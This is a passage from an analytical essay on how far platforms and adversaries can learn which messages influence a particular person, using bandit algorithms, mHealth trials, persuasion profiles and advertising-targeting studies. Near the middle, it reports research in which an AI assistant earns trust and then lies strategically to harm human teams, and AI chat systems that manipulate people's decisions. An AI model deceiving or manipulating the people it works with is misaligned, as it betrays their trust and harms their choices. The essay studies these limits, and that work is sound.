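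To choose between messages A and B, a system needs to know the difference between a person's responses to them. Suppose a man responds to A 13% of the time and to B 10% of the time. One digital twin of him predicts 11.5% for both, which is only 1.5 points off each time but gives no reason to prefer either message. Another predicts 33% and 30%, which is 20 points off each time but gets the 3-point difference exactly right. A twin can therefore predict responses accurately and still be useless for predicting effects, and the reverse is also possible.

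Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found such a mismatch. They tested whether twins built from each of six language models would reproduce 16 experimental effects seen in the human sample. The models' average accuracy ranged only from 67.8% to 72.0%, but the number of effects they reproduced ranged from 5 to 11. The most accurate model reproduced 7, while the less accurate DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11.

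In some of the failures, the twins were too well informed and too sensible to show the weaknesses that a manipulator would want to find. People's guesses about the number of African countries shift towards an arbitrary number they have just seen. That number had little effect on the twins' answers, and three of the models gave the correct answer, 54, at least 92% of the time. In a scenario about a risky vaccine, around 45% of people typically refuse it, but fewer than 10% of the twins did in the five models for which Zhang and Ma give figures.

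Zhang and Ma also describe how a language model can reintroduce confounding. Telling a model that somebody is 65 may also change what it infers about that person's health, income and retirement. Similarly, a model given a fundraising appeal might infer what kind of person receives such appeals. The predicted difference in response to two messages would then partly reflect differences between the inferred recipients.

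These 16 effects were averages over groups, and predicting effects for individuals is harder still. But even weak predictions could be useful, because a system can test thousands of messages on a twin without the target noticing. In the running example, the personalisation gain is 1.2 points multiplied by the correlation between predicted and true individual effects. If twins predicted effects as well as they predicted answers in Peng and colleagues' studies, the gain would be about 0.24 points, as much as a system would get from eight exposures to each message. With Kinzinger and Hartmann's best correlation, it would be about 0.7 points, as much as from around 107 exposures to each. Both correlations are for answers, and there is no good reason to assume that either holds for effects.

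A platform can test whether twins choose the better message for their users without knowing any user's individual effect. It can have each user's twin choose between A and B, send the user one of the two at random, and compare the response rates of users who got their twin's choice with those of the other users. If A works better on everyone, twins that always choose A will also pass, so the platform should compare the twins' choices with the best single message, as Li and Brunskill's test does.

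## Experimenting on one person

Digital twins and groups of similar people can suggest what might work on a target, but a system that controls what the target sees can also test this directly. Such experiments are the best argument for individual causal levers. If the café's app randomly decides each morning whether to send the irregular customer a discount, it avoids confounding and doesn't have to rely on people who resemble him.

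A large effect shows up quickly. Suppose a customer comes in on nine of ten mornings with a discount and three of ten without. If the discount had no effect, a gap at least that wide, in either direction, would occur by chance about one time in fifty. Four weeks of weekday mornings could therefore be enough to detect the discount's effect on him, provided that a discount on one morning doesn't affect what he does on the next.

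### N-of-1 trials, micro-randomised trials and bandits

An N-of-1 trial usually deals with such carry-over by waiting. The experimenter divides one person's time into periods, such as weeks, and picks at random which weeks will have discounts. To let the effects of the previous week wear off, they ignore the first day or two of each week and compare the remaining days. This works only if the gap is long enough, and ignoring two weekdays out of five discards 40% of the mornings.

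In a micro-randomised trial, researchers randomise whether a person gets a message each time one might be useful, often several times a day for weeks, and measure what the person does soon afterwards. They don't wait for any effects of earlier messages to wear off, so the trial measures the effect of one more message on somebody who already receives them at the trial's usual rate. If that rate is three a day, the result may not hold for somebody who gets one a week. Researchers usually average the results over all participants because each person's own results are noisy.

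A bandit algorithm acts on the results as they arrive. In a common version called Thompson sampling, the system sends each message with a probability equal to the chance that it is the best. Suppose a woman has received messages A and B ten times each and has responded three times to A and once to B. If the system began by treating all response rates as equally plausible, there is now about an 84% chance that A works better on her, so the system sends A next with that probability. It then updates the estimate and repeats. If it had instead started from the running example's assumption about how much people differ, shrinkage would have reduced the 84% to 63%.

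The standard bandit assumes that today's action doesn't affect tomorrow's situation, so it can choose the wrong action when effects carry over. If a discount raises the café customer's chance of visiting by 30 percentage points that day but lowers it by 40 the next, the bandit will send discounts more and more often, even though daily discounts would make him less likely to visit than no discounts.

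### HeartSteps

Researchers have tried these methods on walking in a series of trials of a phone app called HeartSteps. The first trial followed 37 adults for 42 days. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* describes how the app randomised whether to suggest a short walk, up to five times a day, at times the user had chosen. The app tailored each suggestion to the user's situation and sent nothing if, for example, the user was already walking. This allowed up to 210 randomised decisions per person. The paper's analysis left out ten of the 37 adults because they never interacted with the app.

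*Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health* describes a later trial that kept randomising walking suggestions and other messages for a year. Even a year does not guarantee a usable record of each person. *A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior* uses only ten participants from this trial, each of whom had to have less than 40% missing data on the main measures and enough variation within their days.

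In another HeartSteps trial, a bandit algorithm chose when to send suggestions. Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Did we personalize?*, analysed 90 days of data from each of its 91 users, who had mildly raised blood pressure. The algorithm ran separately for each user:

1. It started from estimates based on a pilot study. For the first week, the app sent suggestions at random a quarter of the time, and the algorithm only learned from the results.
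2. After that, it made a forecast five times a day of how much a suggestion would increase the user's steps over the next 30 minutes. The forecast depended on where the user was, how irregular their steps had lately been at that time of day, how much they had used the app and how many messages they had recently received.
3. It turned the forecast and its uncertainty into a probability of sending the suggestion. This always stayed between 20% and 80%, so the experiment never stopped.
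4. Each night, it updated its estimates using the day's step counts.

To allow for carry-over, the algorithm kept a running total of recent messages. Each message counted as 1 at first and lost 5% of its remaining weight at every decision time, so its weight halved in a little under three days. The algorithm favoured a suggestion only if the expected benefit exceeded a threshold that depended on this total. The threshold was meant to represent the harm that another message might do later, for example by making the user tired of the app. This is more realistic than ignoring carry-over, but the designers had to decide in advance how quickly a message's influence fades.

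### Real and apparent personalisation

For some users, the algorithm appeared to have learned a clear preference. After the first few days, one user's forecasts stayed above zero in every situation, as if suggestions always helped. Ghosh and colleagues looked for similar patterns among the 63 users with enough reliable data. For 18 of them, the forecast was positive either at least 90% or at most 10% of the time.

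Chance can easily produce such a pattern, because each forecast reuses nearly all the data behind the one before. Similarly, if someone tosses a fair coin every day and keeps a running total of heads minus tails, an early run of heads can keep the total positive for months. Over a long period, the total will spend at least 90% of the time on one side of zero in about two cases out of five.

To see how much of the apparent learning was luck, Ghosh and colleagues built an artificial version of each user. They fitted a model to the user's real step counts, then set the effect of suggestions to zero while keeping the user's actual situations and the unexplained variation in their walking. They ran the algorithm on each artificial user 500 times. Since suggestions had no effect, any preference the algorithm seemed to discover came from the luck of its own random choices.

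About a fifth of the simulated trials contained more than 18 users with a consistent pattern, so finding 18 in the real trial is not evidence of learning. The direction of the patterns is more informative. In the real trial, 17 of the 18 users had forecasts that were nearly always positive, more than in any of the 500 simulated trials, and only one had forecasts that were nearly always negative, fewer than in any simulated trial. When the researchers checked the 18 users one by one, 13 had patterns that hardly ever appeared in simulations of the same user, while the other five could easily have been chance.

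The algorithm had therefore probably learned something true about many users. Ghosh and colleagues call this personalisation, which they define as learning which action works better for a user in a given situation and then choosing it more often. But personalisation in this sense does not show that the algorithm found individual causal levers. If suggestions helped everybody, the algorithm would learn this separately for each user, and an app that sent everyone suggestions would do just as well.

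For 39 of 60 users, again more than in any simulated trial, the forecasts consistently depended on whether the user's recent steps had been regular or irregular. Location mattered consistently for 7 of 12 users, also more than in the simulations, but use of the app mattered for only 4 of 43, fewer than chance alone produced. For most of the 39 users, suggestions seemed to help more when their recent steps had been regular. The app could use that to time its messages, but it could apply much the same rule to most people.

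Ghosh and colleagues also show that an individual graph can be misleading. One user's forecasts depended on regularity in the same direction throughout the study, which happened in only one of that user's 500 simulations. But they also picked two simulated histories at random for illustration. In one of them, the direction was the same about 91% of the time, enough to pass the 90% cut-off, although regularity made no difference to the effect in that simulation.

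The check assumes that the model of each user is right and that the effects of suggestions don't change during the study. It tests whether the algorithm's preferences were due to luck, but not whether users walked more than they would have under a fixed rule.

### Persuasion profiles

*Heterogeneity in the effects of online persuasion* (Kaptein and Eckles, 2012) provides evidence that different messages work best on different people. Its experiments suggest that a company could build a persuasion profile, a record of how one person has responded to different kinds of appeal.

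In the first experiment, 179 students rated science-fiction novels on ten-point scales. Some books came with an appeal to consensus, such as "Over a million copies sold!", and others with an appeal to authority or scarcity, or a neutral message. Appeals to consensus and authority raised ratings on average, while scarcity had no clear effect. But the estimated effect of consensus was negative for 41% of the students, and significantly negative for 13%. If the estimates follow a bell curve with 41% of them below zero, their standard deviation is about four and a half times the average effect. Choosing the wrong appeal could therefore be worse than making none. Some students responded badly to authority but well to consensus, so a seller might gain by switching appeals instead of leaving them out.

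In the second experiment, 70 students used a mock online bookshop in three sessions about a week apart. Differences between people persisted across the sessions, which suggests that they did not just reflect a passing mood. Personality questionnaires explained only a small part of these differences, so a seller who wants to know which appeals work on a customer would learn more by trying them than by asking about the customer's personality.

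It is less certain how much people differ than that they differ. In the first experiment, each student saw a given appeal on only two books, so a student who disliked those two books could appear to dislike the appeal. Kaptein and Eckles therefore treat the spread in that experiment as an upper bound and expect the true share of negative effects to be below 41%. The second experiment used six books per appeal but had no neutral messages, so it could show that people differed in which appeal worked best, but not that any appeal was worse than none.

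Both experiments measured ratings rather than purchases. Neither tested whether using the profiles to choose each person's next appeal works better than giving everyone the best single appeal, so the gain from personalisation remains unknown.

### Steering choices in the laboratory

An adversary can also learn to influence people by practising on a model of them. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained a neural network to predict what people would do next in a simple task. They then trained a second network, the adversary, to steer the simulated people towards a chosen behaviour. The adversary could practise hundreds of thousands of times, which would be impractical with real people. The researchers then tested the adversary on new volunteers in three tasks.

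- **Choosing between two squares.** Volunteers made repeated choices and sometimes won a cent. The adversary decided when each square would pay, but had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each. It had learned from 484 people, and the 157 new volunteers chose its target square 70% of the time, compared with 50% if they had treated the squares equally.
- **Pressing a key.** Volunteers had to press the space bar for one common shape but not for another, rare one. The adversary could change only when the rare shape appeared. Volunteers made an average of 11.7 errors in 350 trials, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.
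- **Investing money.** In each of ten rounds, a volunteer could invest up to 20 units with the adversary. The investment tripled, and the adversary decided how much to return. An adversary trained to maximise its own earnings made large repayments at first, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner that made random repayments.

In the task with two squares, the adversary's main strategy was to hide rewards. It placed them on the unwanted square when the volunteer was unlikely to choose it, so they counted towards the required 25 without attracting the volunteer. In one simulation, the player tended to try the unwanted square once and then switch back, and the adversary learned to put a reward there immediately after each such visit.

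This trick requires the adversary to follow the individual's choices. But the adversary had learned its strategy from other people, and it began each session with no information about the new volunteer. In the key-pressing task, it didn't even receive the volunteer's responses. Its main strategy was to show the rare shape more often towards the end, when people made more mistakes on it. All the extra errors in that task therefore came from a weakness that people tend to share.

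A public competition gives a better idea of how much an adversary gains by reacting to each person. In *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, Dan and Loewenstein (2019) invited researchers to compete at designing reward schedules for the same two-square task. One track was for fixed schedules, which give everyone the same rewards in the same order, and the other was for algorithms that respond to each participant's choices.

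RaCaS, an algorithm from Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem's *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (2025), produced the strongest bias. It rewarded every second choice of the target, then every third, and so on, so that participants felt they were discovering a pattern. If they tried the other option, the pattern stopped until they chose the target again. Participants chose the target 69.8% of the time, almost exactly as often as with Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary, although RaCaS was based on a hunch that people like regularity rather than on a trained model of their choices.

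*Behind RaCaS* reports that the same team's best fixed schedule reached about 64%. So about 14 of the 20 percentage points above an even split required no information about the participant, and reacting to the participant's choices added at most about six. Even six overstates what is specific to the person, because RaCaS reacted to everybody's recent choices by the same rule and did not find something that works on one participant and not on others.

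Fixed schedules also worked better when they were based on a good model of people in general. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025) reports that quantitative models of choice outperformed qualitative psychological principles in the competition. Technion UK (2025) identifies the model behind the winning schedule as CATIE, which describes how people learn from rewards.

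Steering depends heavily on having the right model of the learner. In Dan and Loewenstein's simulations, an artificial learner chose the target 64% of the time under a fixed schedule designed for its type, and 70% under an adaptive one. Under schedules designed for a different type of learner, it chose the target only 53% and 52% of the time, less than the 55% achieved by simply putting the target's rewards first and the other option's rewards last. When Dezfouli and colleagues applied their human-trained adversary to an artificial learner, the learner chose the target only 55% of the time.

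These results can support arguments for or against modelling individuals. An adversary trained on strangers works because most people behave similarly in these tasks, so it doesn't need individual levers. But someone who learns in an unusual way might resist the general strategy, and an adversary would then gain a good deal from a model of that person.

A more recent experiment, *Learning to Lie* (2025), took a step in this direction. People worked in teams with an AI assistant that was honest for the first ten rounds and right 75% of the time. The researchers used data from those rounds to fit a model of how the participants behaved. For the next 15 rounds, the assistant used either this model or a purely data-driven one to decide when to lie. When it lied, it sided with the team member who had been most accurate so far, if that person was wrong in that round. The attack damaged the teams'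 performance, but comparing scores from before and after it began gives only the total damage, not how much of it depended on knowing these particular people.

In conversation, an adversary can react to far more than a choice between two squares, but the adversary may not need much psychological sophistication. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour et al., 2025) reports a trial in which 233 people discussed financial and emotional decisions with AI systems. A system with a simple manipulative objective could be as effective as one that also used established psychological strategies.

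### How much feedback a person provides

The laboratory tasks suit an adversary unusually well because people make a new choice every few seconds and the result is immediate. HeartSteps also gave quick feedback because the app counted steps over the next half hour. In other settings, a system may have to wait much longer to learn whether an action worked.

Suppose a person responds to message A at a rate of a and to message B at a rate of b. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference with an ordinary 5% test, a system needs to send roughly

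total messages ≈ 15.7 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)²

with half of them A and half B. This assumes that occasions are independent and that the person's response rates stay the same. The table applies the formula to some invented cases.

| Behaviour | Response rates | Occasions needed | Occasions available | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping at a post | 10% and 15% | 1,400 | 100 a day | 2 weeks |
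| Opening a notification | 10% and 15% | 1,400 | 1 a day | Almost 4 years |
| Opening a notification, with a very strong lever | 10% and 50% | 33 | 1 a day | 1 month |
| Buying something expensive after an offer | 1% and 1.5% | 15,500 | 1 a day | 42 years |
| Voting | 50% and 75% | 110 | 1 a year | 110 years |

Within weeks, a platform can therefore learn what makes a person stop scrolling, even if the effect is moderate. Within a month, it could also find a very strong lever for getting that person to open notifications. But it could not learn from one person's votes which message gets them to the polls, even if the right message raised their chance of voting from 50% to 75%. A campaign can randomise messages across a million voters in a single election, but that measures only group effects.

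A system that only has to do better than guessing can act before the evidence meets this standard, and a bandit algorithm does so from the start. This helps with notifications, where weak evidence accumulates every day. It helps much less with votes, because five annual elections produce only five outcomes.

Delay makes rare outcomes even harder to learn from. If someone buys a car in June, hundreds of advertisements, conversations and articles since January may have influenced the decision. Even if the platform randomised its own messages, each one probably had little effect, and there is only one purchase to learn from.

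A system can learn faster from an outcome that occurs more often. A car company can count visits to its website instead of sales, and developers can train language models on users' approval instead of on whether the advice helped. But the system then learns what produces clicks or approval. In the running example, suppose the 1.2-point personalisation gain refers to purchases, and the system always sends each person the message that gets more clicks from them. If people's individual effects on clicks and on purchases have a correlation of 0.3, the gain in purchases is only 0.3 × 1.2, or about 0.4 points. If the correlation is negative, the system's choices reduce purchases.

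One person makes too few purchases for the company to estimate this correlation, so it again needs data from other people. It can choose messages based on clicks for some customers and at random for others, then compare how much the two groups buy.

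## Responses that change over time

Almost four years of daily notifications are enough to measure a 5-point effect on one person only if that person responds the same way throughout. People's responses often change. They can get bored of a discount, a new job can change their mornings, and they may stop falling for a tactic once they notice it.

*A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* (2026) distinguishes change that happens regardless of what a system does from change that the system causes. Moods, life events and platform redesigns are examples of the first kind, while boredom and suspicion grow with the number of messages a person receives. A system that sends more messages to learn faster therefore also changes the responses it is measuring.

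### Mood, repetition and new circumstances

Suppose message A works better than B on a woman when she is rested, and worse when she is tired. If the system can detect tiredness, perhaps from a sleep tracker, it can choose the message to suit her state. If it can't, tiredness that passes before the next message does little harm, because a response rate that is 5% and 15% equally often produces the same amount of noise in a yes-or-no outcome as a steady 10%, if it varies independently from one message to the next.

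A low mood that lasts two weeks is a bigger problem because it affects a whole run of responses and looks like a lasting change. Lin and Huang (2026) warn in *A Modularized Framework for Piecewise-Stationary Restless Bandits* that algorithms designed to detect change can mistake such fluctuations for real shifts. A system that restarts after every false alarm discards good data.

Repetition usually weakens a response, an effect psychologists call habituation. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review, describes a study in which people's attention to a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures. But repetition can also help the sender. *Investigation the role of contrast on habituation and sensitisation effects* describes responses that grow stronger over the first few exposures before declining. *Motivating Adherence to Exercise Plans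 Through a Personalized Mobile Health App* cites a large literature showing that merely having seen something before tends to make people like it more.

Since habituation tends to follow a pattern, a system can plan for it, as HeartSteps did by keeping a running total of recent messages. *The Potential Impact of Intelligent Systems for Mobile Health Self-Management Support* simulated patients who received text messages about taking their medicine and grew tired of them. With tailored messages, random messages or simple reminders, the share of days on which patients took their medicine fell back to its starting level of 57%. A learning algorithm did worse at first, partly because its own experiments tired some patients. It then learned to send well-targeted messages on two days and nothing on the third, and the share rose to 70% after 180 days. The researchers had programmed the fatigue into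 the simulation, so the result shows that an algorithm can learn such a rhythm but doesn't show that real patients have one.

Li, Mintz and colleagues (2025), in *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics*, proved a more general result for a bandit algorithm that models both how a response fades and how it recovers after a rest. Over T messages, the algorithm's total loss compared with ideal choices grows no faster than about T^(3/4), so the average loss per message shrinks towards zero. The algorithm also outperformed existing ones on data from two micro-randomised trials, one on physical activity and one on bipolar disorder. However, the proof assumes that the algorithm is given the equations for fading and recovery. The version for many users also assumes that each message has the same basic effect on everybody and that people differ only in how habituated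 they are. That version can therefore learn when to send each person a message, but it cannot learn that a message suits one person better than another for reasons other than habituation.

New circumstances are harder to plan for. A platform can quickly detect the effect of a redesign by pooling data from all its users, but a birth or bereavement may change only one user's responses. Suppose message A used to beat B by 3 percentage points for one woman, and now B beats A by 3. Even if the system knew the old effect exactly, it would need about 390 new exposures to each message for an 80% chance of detecting the reversal. At one message a day, that would take more than two years. If a message that had raised her response rate from 10% to 50% stopped working altogether, about ten exposures to each would be enough.

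### Resistance to a recognised tactic

The café's irregular customer may notice that discounts arrive when he has stayed away for a few days. He could ignore them out of annoyance, or stay away on purpose to get more of them. Either way, his earlier responses would no longer predict his later ones.

People can become less likely to click on a search advertisement when they recognise it as advertising. In *Advertising Disclosures*, Edelman and Gilchrist (2012) changed the labels on search advertisements for a random group of users. People who saw the label "Paid Advertisements" clicked on 25% fewer advertisements than those who saw "Sponsored links", and 27% fewer than those who saw "Ads".

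People also learn from experience without a label. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe how Google measures "ads blindness", a lasting fall in users' tendency to click on its search advertisements. According to their full study, *Focus on the Long-Term*, seeing or clicking on poor advertisements makes users less likely to click in future, while good ones make them more likely to. This weakens the argument that a manipulator can try 100 candidates with little loss and keep what works, because each failure may lower the response to later attempts.

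Recognising that a message is tailored seems to matter less. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, ran three studies with 1,767 participants in total. They chose people who scored high or low on openness to experience and showed them real political advertisements, some of which matched their score. For half the matching advertisements, a pop-up warned of possible targeting. On a five-point scale, participants rated matching advertisements 0.15 to 0.22 points more persuasive than the others. The warning reduced the ratings by only 0.03, 0.03 and 0.06 points in the three studies.

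Carrella and colleagues conclude that the warnings made no practical difference, but their test was lenient. It treated any change of less than 0.126 points as negligible, although a reduction of that size would have removed between 59% and 85% of the advantage of targeting. In the third study, the data are consistent with a warning that removed more than half of that advantage. The participants also knew that the researchers were using answers they had given in earlier surveys, which people tend to mind less than secret inference. Some may have taken the pop-up warning as confirmation that the advertisement suited them.

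These studies don't establish how much resistance a manipulator would meet. Clicks on labelled advertisements fell substantially, but the ratings in the pop-up studies may not reflect how people would behave. None of the experiments followed a person who gradually realised that someone was trying to manipulate them in particular. A manipulator can't count on a tactic continuing to work, even though warnings don't reliably protect its targets.

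### How much old data to keep

When responses change over time, more data is not always better. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) describes two experiments on subscribers that both included an offer of eight weeks for $4.99. The subscribers had similar recorded characteristics, but the effect of the offer looked somewhat different in the second experiment. The researchers therefore used only the newer data to design the targeting rule, though they mention that they could instead have given the older data less weight.

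Suppose a system estimates a woman's current individual effect by averaging her last w pairs of exposures, where each pair has one exposure to message A and one to B. The estimate has two sources of error, and the best choice of w depends on how noisy the data are and how fast responses change.

The first is noise. In the running example, the difference within a pair has a variance of s² = 1,800 squared percentage points, so s is about 42 points. Averaging w pairs reduces the variance to s²/w.

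The second is staleness. Suppose her effect drifts as a random walk, which means that it takes a small random step up or down after each pair, with variance q. All the pairs before the latest step fail to reflect it, while only the oldest pair in the window fails to reflect the earliest step. If j of the w pairs miss a step, that step contributes q(j/w)² to the error variance. Adding this up for every j from 1 to w − 1 gives about qw/3. Therefore:

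error variance ≈ s²/w + qw/3

A longer window reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is smallest when the two are equal:

best window = s × √(3/q)

If the typical step is 0.3 points, then q = 0.09 and the best window is about 245 pairs. Collecting that many takes 16 months at one message a day, and the remaining error is about 3.8 points. In the running example, people's effects differ by only 3 points, so a system that ignored the woman's record and assumed she was average would typically be wrong by 3 points, which is less than the error from using the best window.

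An optimal filter, which gives each pair slightly more weight than the one before, reduces the error only to 3.6 points. Shrinking the estimate towards the average of other people helps more. Calculating how much requires a slightly different model, because a pure random walk would make the differences between people grow without limit. To keep the spread between people at 3 points, we assume that each person's effect also tends to drift back towards the average. The best possible estimate then has an error of 2.6 points and yields a personalisation gain of about 0.6 points. This is half the gain from perfect knowledge, and no more than the system would get from 73 exposures to each message if the woman's responses never changed.

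The step of 0.3 points is an assumption, and no study has measured it. It implies that over 100 pairs, a person's effect typically changes by about as much as people differ from one another. The table shows the results for other rates.

| Typical step per pair | Best window | Error with best window | Error with optimal filter | Personalisation gain with shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 points | 2,450 pairs | 1.2 points | 1.1 points | 1.1 points |
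| 0.1 points | 735 pairs | 2.2 points | 2.1 points | 0.9 points |
| 0.3 points | 245 pairs | 3.8 points | 3.6 points | 0.6 points |
| 1 point | 73 pairs | 7.0 points | 6.5 points | 0.2 points |

With slow drift, the system can eventually get nearly the whole gain of 1.2 points, but it needs a great deal of data. At one message a day, collecting 2,450 pairs takes more than 13 years. If the drift depends on elapsed time and not on the number of messages, the system can reduce the error by sending messages more often, but it would have to send 16 times as many to halve the error, and the person might well get tired of them.

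The system also needs a rough estimate of how fast the person is changing. If it used the 2,450-pair window on someone whose effect moved by 0.3 points per pair, its error would be 8.6 points instead of 3.8. A platform could estimate the typical rate from its other users by checking how quickly their old responses stop predicting their new ones, but that wouldn't show which users were about to change.

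### The reliability paradox

Psychologists have measured how consistently people differ in their responses, though mostly with laboratory tasks. In the Stroop task, people name the colour in which a word appears, and they take longer when the word names a different colour, such as "red" in blue ink. This slowdown is an individual effect and one of the most dependable findings in psychology. In a large project that repeated well-known experiments, every attempt to replicate it succeeded.

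In *The reliability paradox*, Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) tested whether the people who showed the largest effects in one session still did three weeks later. They gave groups of students seven well-established tasks, each with hundreds of trials per session, and an impulsivity questionnaire. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people. A reliability of 1 means everybody gets the same score both times, and 0 means first-session scores don't help predict who will score higher in the second.

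| Measure | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Stroop: slowdown from a conflicting word | 0.60 and 0.66 in two studies |
| Flanker: slowdown from arrows pointing the wrong way | 0.40 and 0.57 in two studies |
| Posner: speed-up from a correct cue | 0.70 |
| Number task: faster left-hand responses to small numbers | 0.22 |
| Navon: faster recognition of a large letter than of the small letters forming it | 0 |
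| Impulsivity questionnaire, five scales | 0.70 to 0.91 |

The group's average Navon effect was about the same in both sessions, but individual results from the first session didn't predict who would have the larger effect in the second. Hedge and colleagues call this a paradox. An experiment gives dependable results when everyone responds in nearly the same way, which leaves few differences by which to rank people. In the first flanker study, the typical measurement error was 15 milliseconds, so a reliability of 0.40 implies that people's true effects differed by only about 12 milliseconds.

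The same explanation applies to messages. Evidence that a message works on people in general is not evidence that a system can find the people it works best on.

Noise and small differences between people can produce low reliability on their own, so low reliability does not show that the students changed within three weeks. Better tests can sometimes solve the problem. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* describes redesigned tasks that measured individual differences reliably in fewer than 100 trials. But *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks*, which used data from more than 250 people, found that researchers may need more than one session to get stable estimates. If somebody is unusually distracted one day, adding trials that day will only give a more precise measure of their distracted performance.

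The questionnaire results are evidence that some traits are stable, and a manipulator can use stable traits. But a lever depends on the difference between two of a person's responses, not on what the person is usually like. In the first flanker study, people's reaction times had reliabilities of 0.74 in the easy condition and 0.66 in the hard one, but the difference between them had a reliability of 0.40. The subtraction removes much of what makes people consistently fast or slow and leaves most of the noise. A platform may therefore know reliably that a man is impulsive without knowing which of two messages works better on him.

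### Targeting rules in changed conditions

Companies face the same problem when they learn a targeting rule in one season and use it in the next. Simester, Timoshenko and Zoumpoulis (2019), in *Targeting Prospective Customers*, studied this with two large field experiments on promotions for new customers. They used the first to train seven machine-learning methods, each of which produced a rule for choosing promotions, and the second to compare these rules with policies that treated everybody the same.

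The methods fell into three families. Model-driven methods estimate how customers' characteristics relate to their responses, distance-driven methods copy what worked on the most similar customers, and classification methods sort customers directly into groups that should get different promotions. When the training data were ideal, the model-driven methods did best. They lost this advantage under four conditions:

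- The mix of customers changed (covariate shift).
- The same kinds of customers responded differently (concept shift).
- The data contained averages for groups of customers in place of individual details.
- Some promotions or outcomes were much more common in the data than others.

Simester and colleagues explain that the model-driven methods make better use of the information in the training data, so their performance falls more when that information deteriorates. The classification methods performed relatively poorly overall.

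In the experiment, the concept shift condition represents a change in people's responses. The best methods lost their lead over the others under this condition, though this does not show that targeting becomes useless. The result does show that a method's success on past data can be a poor guide to its later performance. Forecasts that assume increasingly sophisticated models will find better and better levers should account for this, because the most sophisticated method may also depend most on conditions staying the same.

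### When tracking fails

A system that keeps experimenting can adapt to some change, and research on bandit algorithms shows how much. The usual measure is regret, the reward a system loses compared with one that always chooses the best current option. If response rates never change, a good algorithm's total regret grows much more slowly than the number of messages, so its average regret per message shrinks towards zero.

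Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, worked out what happens when the rates do change. Let K be the number of options, T the number of rounds and V the total change, found by adding up the largest change in any option's response rate from each round to the next. In the worst case, every algorithm has a total regret of at least

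C × (K × V)^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

where C is a constant. Dividing by T gives the average loss per round:

average loss ≥ C × (K × V/T)^(1/3)

V/T is the average change per round. If a person's responses eventually stop changing, V stops growing and the average loss still shrinks to zero. But if they keep changing at a steady rate, V grows in proportion to T and the average loss never disappears, however long the system keeps learning. Slower change makes this permanent loss smaller, but the rate has to fall by a factor of eight to halve the bound on the loss.

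Besbes and colleagues also constructed an algorithm that comes close to this limit. They derived the limit for an especially difficult case, a person whose best option switches at random before any algorithm has had enough time to identify it, so real people may be easier to track.

Sudden changes lead to a similar conclusion. *Weighted Linear Bandits for Non-Stationary Environments* (2019) reports that if an algorithm is told how many changes to expect, its worst-case regret can be as low as about √(number of changes × K × T). The average loss shrinks if changes become rarer, but not if they continue at the same rate. An algorithm that is not told how much change to expect incurs additional regret, and *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (2026) proves a general lower bound on this addition.

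A permanent loss can still be small if response rates change slowly. In *Adapting to a Changing Environment*, Slivkins and Upfal studied options whose response rates wander between 0% and 100% in random steps of typical size σ. With k options, their algorithm keeps the average loss to about kσ, apart from constant and logarithmic factors. No algorithm can reduce the average loss below the order of kσ², even if it learns the exact response rate of each option it tries, because the two best options sometimes have nearly equal rates and the next random step determines which is better.

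With two options and steps of 0.3 percentage points, kσ is only 0.6 points. The two options in that setting typically differ by tens of points, and always choosing the better one would beat a random choice by about 17 points on average. In the running example, steps of the same size eliminated half of a 1.2-point gain. How well tracking works therefore depends on how fast responses change relative to the size of the differences between options.

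In the running example, the rough threshold is 200 pairs of exposures, with one exposure to each message per pair. At that point, a woman's own record should get as much weight as the average of other people. With steps of 0.3 points and a constant spread between people, only a little over a third of her deviation from the average remains after 200 pairs. Her deviation therefore fades about as fast as the system can learn it, and the system gets half of the possible gain. With steps of 1 point, the deviation fades to the same extent within about 17 pairs, and tracking mostly fails. Tracking works well if the deviation lasts for thousands of pairs.

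A strong lever could still be identified if responses changed much faster. Suppose one message gets a response 50% of the time and another 10%. Drift of 0.3 percentage points per pair would leave an error of about 4.5 points in the estimate of this 40-point effect, so the system would almost never choose the wrong message.

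## What targeting gains in advertising, campaigns and conversation

The 1.2-point gain in the running example depends on an assumption about how much people differ. Advertisers, political campaigns and AI researchers have measured the effects of targeting on real people, and their results range from no gain to about 80%. Much of the disagreement comes from what they compared the targeted message with. A comparison with no message mainly shows whether the message works. A comparison with a random message, or with one written for a different kind of person, includes the gain from avoiding bad messages. Only a comparison with the best single message sent to everyone measures the personalisation gain.

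### Advertisements matched to personality

In *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (2017), Matz, Kosinski and colleagues report running three advertising campaigns that reached more than 3.5 million people, mostly on Facebook. Facebook let advertisers target people by the pages they had liked, but not by personality. The researchers had a database that linked millions of users' likes to their personality test scores, so they could reach introverts by targeting people who had liked the science-fiction series "Stargate", for example, and extraverts by targeting people who had liked "Making People Laugh".

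One campaign advertised a British beauty retailer to women. The researchers designed some advertisements for introverts and others for extraverts, and showed both kinds to each audience. The table gives the number of purchases per million women reached.

| Audience | Advertisement for introverts | Advertisement for extraverts |
|---|---|---|
| Introverts | 159 | 81 |
| Extraverts | 114 | 144 |

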